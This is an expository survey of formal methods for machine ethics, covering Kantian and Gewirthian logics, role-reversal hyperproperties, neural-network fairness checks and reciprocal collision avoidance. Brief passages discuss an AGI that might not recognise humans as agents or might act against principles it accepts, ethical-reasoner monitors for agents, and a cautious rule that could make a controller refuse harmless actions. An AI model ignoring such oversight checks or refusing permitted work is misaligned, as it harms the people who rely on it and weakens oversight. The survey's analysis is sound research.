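The universal law and the first fact imply that somebody makes a false promise. Lenders then believe no promises, by the third fact, so promising no longer gets anyone the money, by the second. But anyone who acts on Karli's maxim must see their promise as a way of getting the money. Karli would therefore be willing a world in which her promise both works and doesn't work, so the maxim is impermissible.

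The third fact is the weak point, because people do make false promises and others still lend money. If this fact were true, a single liar would already have made Karli's plan useless, even without a universal law. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional failures, and plans to add expressions such as "few" and "most" to the logic. That would make the fact more believable, but someone would then have to specify how many liars it takes before lenders stop believing promises.

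The universal-law test and the golden rule also give different results for the passage. The maxim "I will give way to the other robot in order to get across safely" passes the own-preferences version of the golden rule, since any robot with somewhere to go would accept being let through first. But if both robots always give way, neither gets across, so the maxim fails Olson's test, given that the other robot is also trying to cross. "I will enter at once in order to be first" fails too, because two robots that meet inside can't both be first. The eager and polite controllers therefore both fail the test, but a maxim of taking turns could pass.

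The logic can also distinguish acts that look the same. A surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save their life passes the test, because the operation would still work if every surgeon did it. A rule such as "never cut anyone" would need an exception for this. Olson also derives a duty to help others from the facts that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can stay alive without some help. In a world where nobody helped, Karli would be dead and could not will anything. This contradiction gives only a duty to help somebody sometimes, whereas the contradiction in the false promise gives a strict prohibition.

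Whether an act passes the test can depend on how someone describes it. Olson points out that killing Jan could appear in the logic as "destroying a collection of cells", an accurate description that might pass. Olson also leaves conditions such as "when I am short of money" out of maxims, because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want. Describing acts properly probably still requires moral judgement.

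Permissibility checks also cannot be fully automated. Showing that a maxim is permissible requires showing that *no* contradiction follows from it, and no algorithm can do this for every set of facts in a logic as expressive as Olson's. Olson's logic treats a maxim as impermissible if nobody can prove it permissible. This is cautious, but a controller that followed this rule might refuse harmless actions.

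### Stating reasons in general terms

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, suggest a way to stop people from tailoring their maxims. They treat an action as a conditional plan: if reasons C apply, do A. Their generalisation principle requires that the agent can rationally believe the plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons acted on it:

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

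Here, P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". The arrow ⇒ means that someone takes the reasons as sufficient for the action. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because they want one and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons stole, the shop would lock up its watches. The thief's belief that they can get away with it would then be false, so the plan fails the test. A thief who doesn't mind being robbed would pass the own-preferences version of the golden rule but would still fail this one.

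An ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to a meeting on time might tailor the reasons narrowly: "I am late for an appointment with my boss, the traffic is heavy and I can get away with it." Few drivers are ever in that position, so the plan would still work if all of them acted on it. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general reasons that truly describe the driver's thinking. If the driver would also use the siren when late to collect the children, the boss is irrelevant, and the real reason is that being on time is important. If every driver used the siren for that reason, the city would crack down and the plan would no longer work.

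Like Gensler's rule, this test cannot be applied from a record of behaviour alone, because a driver who has misused the siren once may have had either reason. A rule-based controller is easier to examine than a driver, because the guard of each plan specifies when the program will act, and an engineer can run the program in situations that have not yet occurred. However, the guard does not show why the programmer chose that condition. The agent in Hooker and Kim's formulas is the human programmer, and the test applies to the rules that the programmer gives the machine. They do not treat the machine itself as a moral agent in the full sense.

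Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, explain that logic can derive from a plan and a principle a "test proposition" that must be true if the plan is ethical, but observation has to establish whether it is true. To evaluate the theft, a researcher could ask shop owners how they would respond if stealing became common. If a company programmed its ambulances to use sirens on every trip, someone would have to find out whether other drivers would begin to ignore the sirens. This approach lets people dispute the facts that Olson assumed.

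Kim and colleagues add a principle of autonomy, which forbids plans that are inconsistent with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. McDonald (2022) objects in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* that this is too strict. Suppose two guests at a party each plan to take the last slice of brie. Their plans conflict, yet whoever reaches the table first does nothing wrong. Likewise, if each robot plans to cross the passage first, their plans are inconsistent, and both violate the principle as written.

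McDonald also argued that applying the tests requires judging what is rational to believe and what an agent's reasons are, and that the AI systems of the time could not do this. Language models now make comparable judgements when they decide whether a monitor's plain-English condition holds.

### People as means and as ends

Another form of Kant's categorical imperative forbids treating a person merely as a means. Bentzen and Lindner (2017), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turned this rule into a check on a causal model and added it to HERA, the ethical reasoning system that the smart-home agent JUNO later used.

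The modeller lists the possible actions and their consequences, and writes an equation for what causes what. The modeller also marks which consequences are the agent's goals, and whom each action or consequence benefits or harms. The program then applies two definitions. An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none harms them. It treats a person as a means if it affects them through something that helps to bring about a goal. The action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

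In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because seeing her delight will make Celia happy. Celia's happiness is his only goal, so he is using Alice as a means to it, and the program forbids the gift even though everybody gains from it. If the modeller adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, the program permits the same gift. All the versions of the golden rule that concern single acts would presumably allow it in both cases, since Alice likes getting flowers and Bob would too. Here too, someone who watched Bob hand over the flowers could not tell whether he had broken the rule.

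Bentzen and Lindner also tried a broader definition, under which an action treats everyone affected by its direct consequences as a means. The choice of definition matters when someone can divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. Diverting it is permissible under the narrower definition, because the one person's death does not help to save the five, but impermissible under the broader one. Bentzen and Lindner leave the choice to the modeller.

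The check permits some conduct that the golden rule would condemn. If Alice is drowning and Bob walks on, he is not using her for anything, so the check permits him to rescue her or ignore her. Bentzen and Lindner had to add a second principle that requires the agent to choose, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. They found no satisfactory way to express Kant's claim that people should not waste their talents.

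### Gewirth's principle, from proposal to proof

These systems assume a moral principle and work out what follows from it. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive the principle itself from the mere fact of acting for a purpose. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) proposed using this derivation to restrain artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and act independently at least as well as people can.

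Gewirth's principle of generic consistency requires agents to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. Kornai calls it a variant of the golden rule. It is narrower in one respect, because it protects a fixed pair of goods instead of whatever someone happens to want. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good.
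3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. This reasoning depends only on my being an agent with purposes, so every such agent has the same right.

Kornai wanted a guarantee strong enough to rely on when humanity's existence is at stake, and estimated that this would allow at most one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. Even the best physical measurements are accurate only to about 12 digits, so Kornai looked to mathematics. No AI can square the circle with ruler and compass, however intelligent it is and whatever its goals. Kornai hoped to bind AI to ethical principles in the same way, and the first step was to replace Gewirth's book-length argument with a formal proof.

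*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) presents such a proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The proof required a logic that handles obligation and possibility together with the word "I", because Gewirth's argument starts in the first person and ends with a claim about everyone. Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop.

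The proof assistant accepts the conclusion only because the researchers supplied the premises, including some that Gewirth left unstated. One is that if an agent must regard something as good and it is possible, then it ought to be brought about. Another amends the principle that "ought" implies "can", so that if something ought to happen, it also *ought to be* possible. A third defines interference so that someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is impossible.

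Each of these is open to challenge. Critics of Gewirth have long suspected that no argument could get from "I want this" to "others ought not to stop me", and the premise about goodness is where "ought" enters the proof. A sceptic can now reject that one line instead of searching hundreds of pages for a mistake. The definition of interference works in both directions, so if an illness makes it impossible for someone to be well, the definition oddly implies that somebody is interfering with them, even if nobody caused the illness.

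Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used a program to check that the premises do not contradict one another. It found an imaginary world with only one individual in which all the premises are true. This does not show that the premises can all be true when there are two agents, the minimum for rights against interference to matter.

Kant's example of the judge is a problem here as well, because prison takes away the freedom that the theorem protects, and the theorem has no exception for criminals. Unlike the golden rule, Gewirth's principle does not depend on what people happen to want, but anyone applying the formal version would still have to add rules for conflicts between one agent's rights and another's.

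### From a theorem to a controller

If every premise is true, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's theorem establishes that agents ought not to interfere with one another's freedom and well-being, but not that any particular agent refrains. Verifying a controller means proving C, E ⊨ φ, where C is the controller, E is a model of its environment and φ is the specification. The theorem includes neither C nor E, so at most it gives a reason for choosing a certain φ.

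The comparison with squaring the circle fails here because squaring the circle is impossible, while people violate one another's rights every day. In the logic behind the Isabelle proof, something is obligatory only if it could fail to happen, so if others ought not to interfere with an agent, it must be possible for them to interfere.

Kornai anticipated much of this. An AI could accept the principle but fail to recognise humans as agents, much as people deny rights to animals they regard as automata. It could also accept the argument and still act against it, since people often live with contradictory beliefs. And the argument applies only to agents that choose their own purposes, not to instruments that carry out someone else's. Kornai concedes that this distinction may be very hard to make from behaviour alone. He suggests that more capable agents that accept the principle would restrain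 those that don't, but calls this speculative.

An engineer would do better not to rely on the AI's acceptance. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes a design in which a planner proposes actions and a separate ethical reasoner assesses each one before the system carries it out. The reasoner uses an explicit theory, such as Gewirth's, and data about the situation. This design resembles the monitors for language-model agents, and a guarantee for it would depend on similar conditions. The logic Benzmüller and colleagues use for their theories is undecidable. They report that this often does not hinder experiments, but a moving robot would still need a safe action for when no answer arrives in time.

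The reasoner also needs facts stated in the theory's terms. Suppose a patient with a walking frame is waiting at the end of the hospital passage, and the post robot's planner proposes to enter. Gewirth's theorem applies only if something has identified the shape in the camera image as an agent with purposes. The reasoner must then determine whether a minute's wait interferes with the patient's well-being, which the theorem does not settle. If the hospital enters a rule that delays of less than two minutes do not count, the robot may go in. A verifier can prove that the robot never exceeds two minutes, but the Isabelle proof does not justify choosing two minutes over one.

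## Testing role reversal by comparing two runs

Gewirth's theorem and Gensler's rule both depend on things that a robot's movements don't show, such as who counts as an agent and what the robot is willing to accept. A role-reversal test needs only the robot's conduct, because it swaps the positions of two parties and checks whether the controller treats each as it previously treated the other.

The test has to compare runs. Suppose that every day one of the two hospital robots carries blood samples and the other carries post, and consider three rules for meetings at the passage:

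- Whichever robot carries the samples goes first.
- Whichever robot carries the post goes first.
- A goes first.

Putting the post first is foolish, but only "A goes first" favours a particular robot. On a day when A has the samples, "A goes first" produces the same run as "samples first", and on a day when B has them, the same run as "post first". A formula that classifies one run at a time and accepts both impartial rules must therefore also accept "A goes first". Detecting the favouritism requires comparing the runs from the two days.

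### Requirements on sets of runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such requirements. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *sets* of runs, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all the system's possible runs together. Every hyperproperty combines a safety hyperproperty with a liveness hyperproperty, which extends Alpern and Schneider's earlier theorem about ordinary properties.

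Many standard examples come from computer security. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, describes noninterference, which requires that an outsider sees the same thing whatever a secret user does. No single run can show whether a system leaks secrets this way, because it doesn't include what the outsider would have seen if the secret user had acted differently.

The language HyperLTL extends temporal logic with variables that stand for runs. ∀π means "for every run π" and ∃π means "for at least one run π". For the passage without loads, role reversal can be written as:

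∀π ∀π′ (G mirrored-steps(π, π′) → G mirrored-positions(π, π′))

Steps are mirrored if A acts in π whenever B acts in π′, and vice versa. Positions are mirrored if A's condition in π is B's condition in π′, and vice versa. The formula therefore requires that if the robots get the same chances to act in both runs with their names swapped, they also end up in the same places with their names swapped. Without the requirement that steps be mirrored, a controller would fail the test because of runs in which only one robot ever had a chance to move.

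An ordinary model checker can check this formula by running two copies of the model side by side, a technique called self-composition. Each state of the combined model is a pair of states, so the nine states of the passage become 9 × 9 = 81. Two runs of the passage are one run of the combined model, so the formula becomes an ordinary requirement on single runs.

With two eager robots and mirrored steps, the search reaches only nine of the 81 pairs. In each pair, the second state is the mirror image of the first, as (waiting, inside) is of (inside, waiting), so the eager controller passes. If A always goes first, the search finds a violation after one step. Both robots act in both copies, but A enters each time, so both copies reach (inside, waiting) and the states are not mirror images.

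Comparing k runs of a model with n states can require nᵏ combined states, which is manageable for two runs of a small model. The amount of computation grows much faster for formulas that mix "for every run" with "for at least one run". According to Finkbeiner, every switch between the two adds another exponential.

Testing is a poor substitute here because it requires two runs that match in the right way. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) notes that random simulation is unlikely to produce the specific conditions that a symmetry requirement assumes.

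### Why identical robots collide or stand still

For a controller without memory, whose choice depends only on the current joint state, role reversal reduces to a condition on states. Let s* be the state s with the two robots' conditions exchanged. The condition is:

action of A in s = action of B in s*, for every state s

The controller decides only whether a waiting robot enters, so this takes three comparisons, one for each state the other robot can be in (waiting, inside or done). Each compares A's choice when B is in that state with B's choice when A is in that state.

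If the robots can act at the same instant, no deterministic, memoryless controllers that meet this condition are both safe and live. The starting state, (waiting, waiting), is its own mirror image, so A and B must choose the same action there. Either both enter and can collide, like the eager robots, or both wait and stand still, like the polite ones.

Giving the robots memory doesn't help if their memories start with the same contents. In a run where they always act at the same time, they see mirror images of the same situation, store the same things and make the same choices.

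But the simultaneous step is essential. Eager robots that act one at a time are impartial as well as safe and live, because the environment breaks the tie.

Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved a similar result for the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about shared resources. The philosophers sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat. They all follow the same deterministic program from the same starting state, with no coordinator. The proof uses a schedule in which each philosopher takes one action in turn per round. After every round, all the philosophers are in the same state as one another. Since neighbours can't eat at the same time, nobody ever eats. For example, if the program is "pick up the left chopstick, then wait for the right one", they all sit holding one chopstick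 for ever.

For the two-party case, *Symmetric and Economical Solutions to the Mutual Exclusion Problem* likewise finds that no symmetric solution can be deterministic. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesizing Reactive Systems from Hyperproperties*, reached the same conclusion automatically for a problem almost identical to the passage. Two processes request a shared resource, every request must eventually succeed, and the processes must never hold it at the same time. Their tool, which tries to build a controller from the specification alone, built one that met these requirements but favoured one process. When the researchers added a symmetry formula in HyperLTL, the tool produced a counterexample showing that no controller could satisfy the whole specification.

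### Three ways to break the tie

The simplest solution is to give A priority. A enters unless B is inside, and B enters only when A is done. The robots never collide and both get across, but the controllers fail one of the three comparisons because, when both robots are waiting, A enters and B does not.

Lamport's bakery algorithm, a classic method for sharing a resource between programs, has a small priority of this kind. Each program draws a numbered ticket, and the lowest number goes first. If two programs draw the same number at the same moment, the one with the lower identity number goes first. *HyperQB* (2021), which presents a model checker for hyperproperties, reports that this tie-break violates symmetry. A similar rule might matter to two hospital wards whose robots met every morning, because the same ward's robot would have to wait after every tie.

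The robots could instead share a turn marker that records who goes first when both are waiting. The marker is now part of the state, so exchanging the robots also changes the name on it. The mirror image of "both waiting, A's turn" is "both waiting, B's turn". No state is its own mirror image any more, so the impossibility proof no longer applies. A enters on A's turn and B enters on B's turn, which passes the test. Finkbeiner and colleagues found the same solution when they added a "tie" signal that takes opposite values in the two runs, and their tool could then build a controller. Lehmann and Rabin deliberately excluded this solution by requiring all shared variables to start with the same value.

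But the test doesn't check how the marker is set. If the marker names A every day, A always goes first, and the controllers still pass because they would let B go first if the marker named B. An engineer who wants the robots to take turns must add a requirement that the marker changes after each meeting. This is an ordinary safety property, since two successive meetings with the same name on the marker would violate it.

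The third solution uses chance. Whenever both robots are waiting, each tosses a coin to decide whether to claim the passage, and a robot enters only if it has claimed it and the other hasn't. Each round has a 1 in 2 chance that exactly one robot claims the passage, so the probability that both are still waiting after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. The probability that they wait forever is zero, although such a run is possible. "Both robots are eventually done" is therefore true with probability 1 but not on every run. The robots never collide, provided that neither acts on an out-of-date claim.

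Lehmann and Rabin solved the philosophers' problem in much the same way. Each philosopher chooses at random which chopstick to pick up first, and puts it back if the other is unavailable. With probability 1, a table with a hungry philosopher never gets stuck, even if an adversary who knows all the past choices decides who acts next. An individual philosopher can still starve, so they set out to design a stronger version in which everyone eventually eats. They called proofs about such systems "extremely slippery" and said theirs followed a series of incorrect ones. The developers of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, have since modelled the algorithm for computer analysis.

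Controllers that make random choices need a different role-reversal formula. If A wins the toss in some run, comparing that run with itself violates the ∀π ∀π′ version. *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2020) uses a ∀π ∃π′ version for the bakery algorithm, which requires every run to have a mirror image among the possible runs. The coin-tossing robots satisfy this, but so would robots using a lottery that A wins 99 times in 100, because B can still win. To rule out such a lottery, the test has to compare probabilities.

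| Controller | Never inside together | Both get across | Passes role reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | no | yes | yes |
| Polite | yes | no | yes |
| Priority for A | yes | yes | no |
| Turn marker | yes | yes | yes, if the marker is exchanged too |
| Random claims | yes | with probability 1 | yes, if the test compares probabilities |

Each of the eager robots would drive into the other, and would do the same with their positions exchanged. They treat each other equally but not well, so role reversal can only supplement a safety requirement.

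### Which facts change places

The turn marker passes only because the exchange includes it, and the engineer faces the same choice about every other fact in the state. Suppose that the hospital robots have serial numbers, 1 for A and 2 for B, as well as different loads. The verdict on two possible rules then depends on what the test exchanges:

| Facts exchanged | "Samples go first" | "Lower serial number goes first" |
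|---|---|---|
| Positions | fails | fails |
| Positions and loads | passes | fails |
| Positions, loads and serial numbers | passes | passes |

If the test swaps only the robots' positions, a sensible rule fails, because B enters with the samples and A, still carrying post, does not. If the test swaps everything that distinguishes the robots, including their programs, every controller passes, because this is equivalent to swapping their names.

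Moral philosophers often require people to treat others alike in relevantly similar circumstances, and Gensler's "in the same situation" has much the same purpose. In the formal test, the list of exchanged facts defines which circumstances are relevant. Loads belong on the list because a patient may be waiting for the samples, but serial numbers don't because nothing that matters to anyone depends on them. Battery charge is harder to classify, since a robot that is about to run out of power might reasonably go first, but this would also reward a ward that never charges its robot. A model checker can run the test with or without battery charge on the list, but it can't determine which version is right.

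Even a good list leaves some ties. If both robots carry samples, the starting state is symmetric again, so they need a marker or a coin flip to break the tie.

### Two people who differ in one attribute

A machine's conduct usually matters most to people, who have no controller to verify, but the test can still compare how the machine treats two people. Researchers have done this for neural networks that make decisions about people, such as whether someone is a good credit risk. They change a protected attribute such as gender, age or race, keep every other input the same and check whether the decision changes. If it never does, they call the network individually fair.

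*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) illustrates the idea with a tiny hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, a gender and 0 to 5 years of experience. That makes 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs who differ only in gender. The network is unfair because it gives a positive decision to a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience, but a negative one to a man with the same score and experience.

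Most networks have far too many pairs to list. The tool, also called FairQuant, takes a region of inputs and computes one range of outputs for the women in it and another for the men. If both ranges lie on the same side of the decision threshold, everyone in the region gets the same decision, so the region is fair. If they lie on opposite sides, every pair in the region is unfair. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the region, as in branch-and-bound. In the hiring example, after the first split, FairQuant proves fairness for everyone with a score of 4 or 5, or 12 of the 30 pairs.

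Kim, Wang and Wang tested 32 networks, with a limit of half an hour for each:

| Decision and protected attribute | Networks | Most hidden neurons | Share of inputs proved fair | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a bank's client take up an offer? (age) | 8 | 300 | 84–96% | 71 s |
| Is someone a credit risk? (age) | 5 | 124 | 33–99.8% | 32 s |
| Does someone earn over $50,000? (gender) | 12 | 200 | 19–91% | 8 min |
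| Will a defendant reoffend? (race) | 7 | 10,000 | 97–98% | 101 s |

FairQuant found unfair pairs in all 32 networks. Of these, 25 came from *Fairify* (2022), an earlier tool that had found 19 of them unfair and left six undecided. The largest networks weren't the hardest to analyse, probably because the networks that predict reoffending take only six inputs and the others take 13 to 20. The percentages give equal weight to every possible combination of inputs, including combinations that no real person has, so they don't measure the share of real applicants a network treats fairly.

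The researchers also tried self-composition. They merged two copies of a network, one for each group, and gave the result to α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 verification competition. It found an unfair pair within seconds, which was enough to show that the network was unfair, so it did not measure how much of the network was fair. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why existing tools can handle such questions. Adding a fixed number of neurons to compare the outputs turns a fairness question into an ordinary question about the range of an output.

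More recent work tries to produce fair networks instead of just finding unfair ones. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, start with an untrained network that Fairify can prove fair, then train it by a method that they prove preserves fairness. This avoids verifying the finished network, which is much harder. In their most extreme test, which predicted who would pass a bar exam, changing the recorded gender left an ordinary network's prediction unchanged for only 26 per cent of people. With their method it was 100 per cent, and accuracy was almost the same. Across all nine tests, average accuracy fell only from 80.8 to 80.2 per cent, although it fell from 72.5 to 67.8 per cent when predicting reoffending. They also trained a network with about 8.4 million parameters this way.

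*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts a trained network until it provably gives each of 100 chosen people the same decision as anyone who differs from them only in the protected attribute. Across the full datasets, the share of people whose decision depended on that attribute fell from 10.6 to 0.4 per cent on average, and accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points. The proof covers only the 100 people and their counterparts, so the improvement for everyone else is measured rather than proven.

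Ma and colleagues also tried a looser definition, in which two people count as similar even if their working weeks differ by an hour. A network can satisfy this definition for everybody only by ignoring working hours. People who work 39 and 40 hours must get the same decision, as must people who work 40 and 41, and continuing the chain means that people who work 10 and 70 must too. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* also discusses an older definition that avoids this problem by limiting how much a score may change for a given difference between two people.

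Like the eager robots, a network can treat everyone equally without treating anyone well. A network with all its weights set to zero is useless, but Zhang and Sun point out that it passes the fairness check for every protected attribute because it gives everyone the same answer.

Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs is an even easier way to pass. A network that never receives an applicant's gender can't change its decision when someone changes the gender on the form. It may still turn down more women than men if it penalises part-time work and more women work part-time. The test misses this because it changes gender but not working hours. To catch it, the test would also have to change a woman's hours to what she would have worked as a man, which no database records.

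## Checking reciprocity between agents that respond to each other

Robots and drivers deal with others who react to them, whereas a job applicant cannot change a hiring network's decision by treating the network differently. In encounters between agents that react to each other, people often expect reciprocity, meaning that what one agent does for another depends on what the other does, or can be expected to do, in return. Checking one controller is then not enough, because the outcome depends on both agents.

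### Sharing the work of avoiding a collision

Suppose two robots meet in a hospital corridor wide enough for both. If each expects the other to drive straight on, both swerve. Each may then find the way ahead clear, swing back and have to swerve again. In *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (2011), Jur van den Berg and colleagues addressed this problem with optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), in which each robot makes half of the change needed to avoid a collision.

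ORCA treats the robots as discs. Whether they collide depends on A's velocity relative to B, v = v_A − v_B. Let O be the set of relative velocities that would make the discs collide within the next τ seconds. If v is in O, let u be the smallest change that takes it to the edge of O, and let n be the direction that points straight out of O there. The robots must choose new velocities v_A′ and v_B′ that satisfy:

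(v_A′ − v_A − u/2) · n ≥ 0

(v_B − v_B′ − u/2) · n ≥ 0

The first condition requires A to make at least half of the change u, measured in the direction n. The second requires B to change by at least as much in the opposite direction. Adding them gives

(v_A′ − v_B′ − v − u) · n ≥ 0

so the new relative velocity is on or beyond the line that touches O at v + u. O is convex, which means it has no dents, so all of it is on the near side of that line. If both robots keep their new velocities, the worst they can do in the next τ seconds is touch.

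Suppose two robots, A and B, each have a radius of 0.5 m and are driving straight at each other at 1 m/s, with their centres 10 m apart. The smallest change in their relative velocity that avoids a collision is 0.2 m/s, almost all of it sideways, so each robot contributes 0.1 m/s. If B drives straight on instead, A's half is not enough to prevent a collision, because their centres would come within 0.5 m of each other. A recalculates many times a second and may still get round B by changing its velocity further each time, but the guarantee no longer applies. Because walls don't move, van den Berg and colleagues make the robot responsible for the whole change when it is avoiding one.

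When the robots meet exactly head-on, they also need to agree on which side to pass. If A moves to its right and B to its left, both move towards the same wall and remain on a collision course. Requiring each robot to keep to its own right, as in the rule for aircraft, solves this and treats both robots alike.

The guarantee covers only safety. The one-lane passage leaves no room to move sideways, and with the numbers above, each robot can satisfy its condition only by slowing from 1 m/s to a stop, which leaves the two standing face to face. In a dense crowd, a robot may have no velocity that satisfies the conditions for all its neighbours. ORCA then selects the velocity that violates them least, and safety is no longer guaranteed.

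### Following distance as a shared duty

Drivers don't divide their duties equally. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. They point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from steering into it, so it cannot guarantee that it will never be in a collision. RSS aims instead to guarantee that the car never causes one.

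The RSS following distance, which the earlier road-law example compared with the two-second rule, has a general formula. The front car, travelling at v_f, brakes at b_f, the hardest braking that RSS assumes. The rear car, travelling at v_r, may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_r or harder. The gap has to cover the difference between their stopping distances:

d = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

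If this is negative, the required distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because, after the two speeds become equal, the front car is the slower one. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The front car needs 25 m to stop. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 65.4 m, including the distance it covers during its response time, so the safe distance is 40.4 m. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 37.8 m, and the safe distance is 12.8 m.

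When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must stay within the acceleration limit during its response time, then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove by induction, from one safe moment to the next, that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the rule in KeYmaera X, proves it safe and optimal, and extends the safety proof to compiled code.

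The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_f. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m instead of 25, and a rear car that kept a gap of 12.8 m hits it. Assuming no limit on braking would remove this risk, but every car ahead would have to be treated as if it were standing still. The car with the weaker brakes would then need a gap of 65.4 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. They want regulators to set the limits, which amounts to deciding how far drivers may rely on one another.

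When two cars meet in the same lane, RSS requires both to brake, with the one on the wrong side braking harder. If both are travelling at 20 m/s, and the car in its proper lane brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 8 m/s², they need 65.4 + 37.8 = 103.2 m between them. If the car on the wrong side keeps going, the other cannot prevent a crash by braking, and under RSS the car that failed to respond is responsible. If every car meets its duties and the assumptions are true, there are no collisions.

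A car's duties to its neighbours can conflict if engineers choose them carelessly. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), each neighbour puts an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest, so it satisfies them all. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car with another close ahead might have to speed up and brake at once. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) expresses RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively.

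### "I'll do my part if you do yours"

Engineers often use assume-guarantee reasoning to verify the parts of a system separately. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) uses ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ to mean that any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also satisfies property P. In the simplest rule, one component guarantees P if A is true, and the other guarantees A unconditionally. In a reciprocal arrangement, each component's guarantee depends on the other's, so the reasoning is circular.

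Circular reasoning can be sound for safety properties. Suppose each robot in the corridor promises to keep to its own side at every step, provided that the other has done so at every earlier step. If either robot ever left its side, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both robots would have kept to their sides until then, so their promises would require them to do so at that step too. The word "earlier" is essential, because if each robot promised only to keep to its side at any step when the other did, both could leave at the same step without breaking a promise.

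The polite robots at the one-lane passage show why this argument fails for liveness properties. If each robot keeps getting chances to act, the polite controller satisfies these two formulas:

F doneB → F doneA

F doneA → F doneB

Each robot will cross if the other does, because a polite robot enters as soon as the other is out of the way. Both formulas are true, but neither robot ever crosses. The argument about the first broken promise does not apply here, because there is no first moment at which an "eventually" property fails.

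*Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) traces how researchers dealt with this problem. Misra and Chandy's early method covered only safety properties. Stark then gave a rule for liveness properties that do not depend on one another circularly, and McMillan found one that allows circular reasoning about liveness. The 2015 paper constructs specifications that avoid circular dependencies. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) extends both one-way and circular rules to probabilistic systems, including those whose probabilities are unknown.

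At the passage, an engineer can remove the circularity by having A cross unconditionally and B cross once A is done. This is the controller that gives A priority, so it solves the problem but does not treat A and B equally.

### Tit-for-tat after a mistake

Agents that meet repeatedly can each respond to what the other did last time. Suppose two hospital wards share the passage through a booking system. Each ward's robot can cooperate by booking the passage only when needed, or defect by booking it early just in case. If both cooperate, each saves 3 minutes, and if both defect, each saves 1. If only one defects, it saves 5 minutes and the other saves none. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In any single round, a robot saves more time by defecting, whatever the other does, but both save more if both cooperate than if both defect.

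Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. As a controller it is a machine with two states, "cooperate" and "defect". It makes the move its state names, then goes to the state that matches the other player's move. Two such machines cooperate for ever if nothing goes wrong. But suppose one robot books early by mistake. The requirement that cooperation returns can be written as:

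G (mistake → F (cooperateA ∧ cooperateB))

The environment model allows one mistake and no more. This table shows each pair's moves, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay, lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake | D, C | D, C |
| 1 round later | C, D | D, D |
| 2 rounds later | D, C | C, C |
| 3 rounds later | C, D | C, C |

Tit-for-tat fails to restore cooperation after one player defects by mistake. The players take turns punishing each other for the previous punishment, and a model checker returns this loop as the counterexample. A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3, and otherwise switches. After the mistake, the player who earned 5 defects again and the one who earned 0 switches to defecting. Both then earn 1, so both switch back, and cooperation returns two rounds after the mistake.

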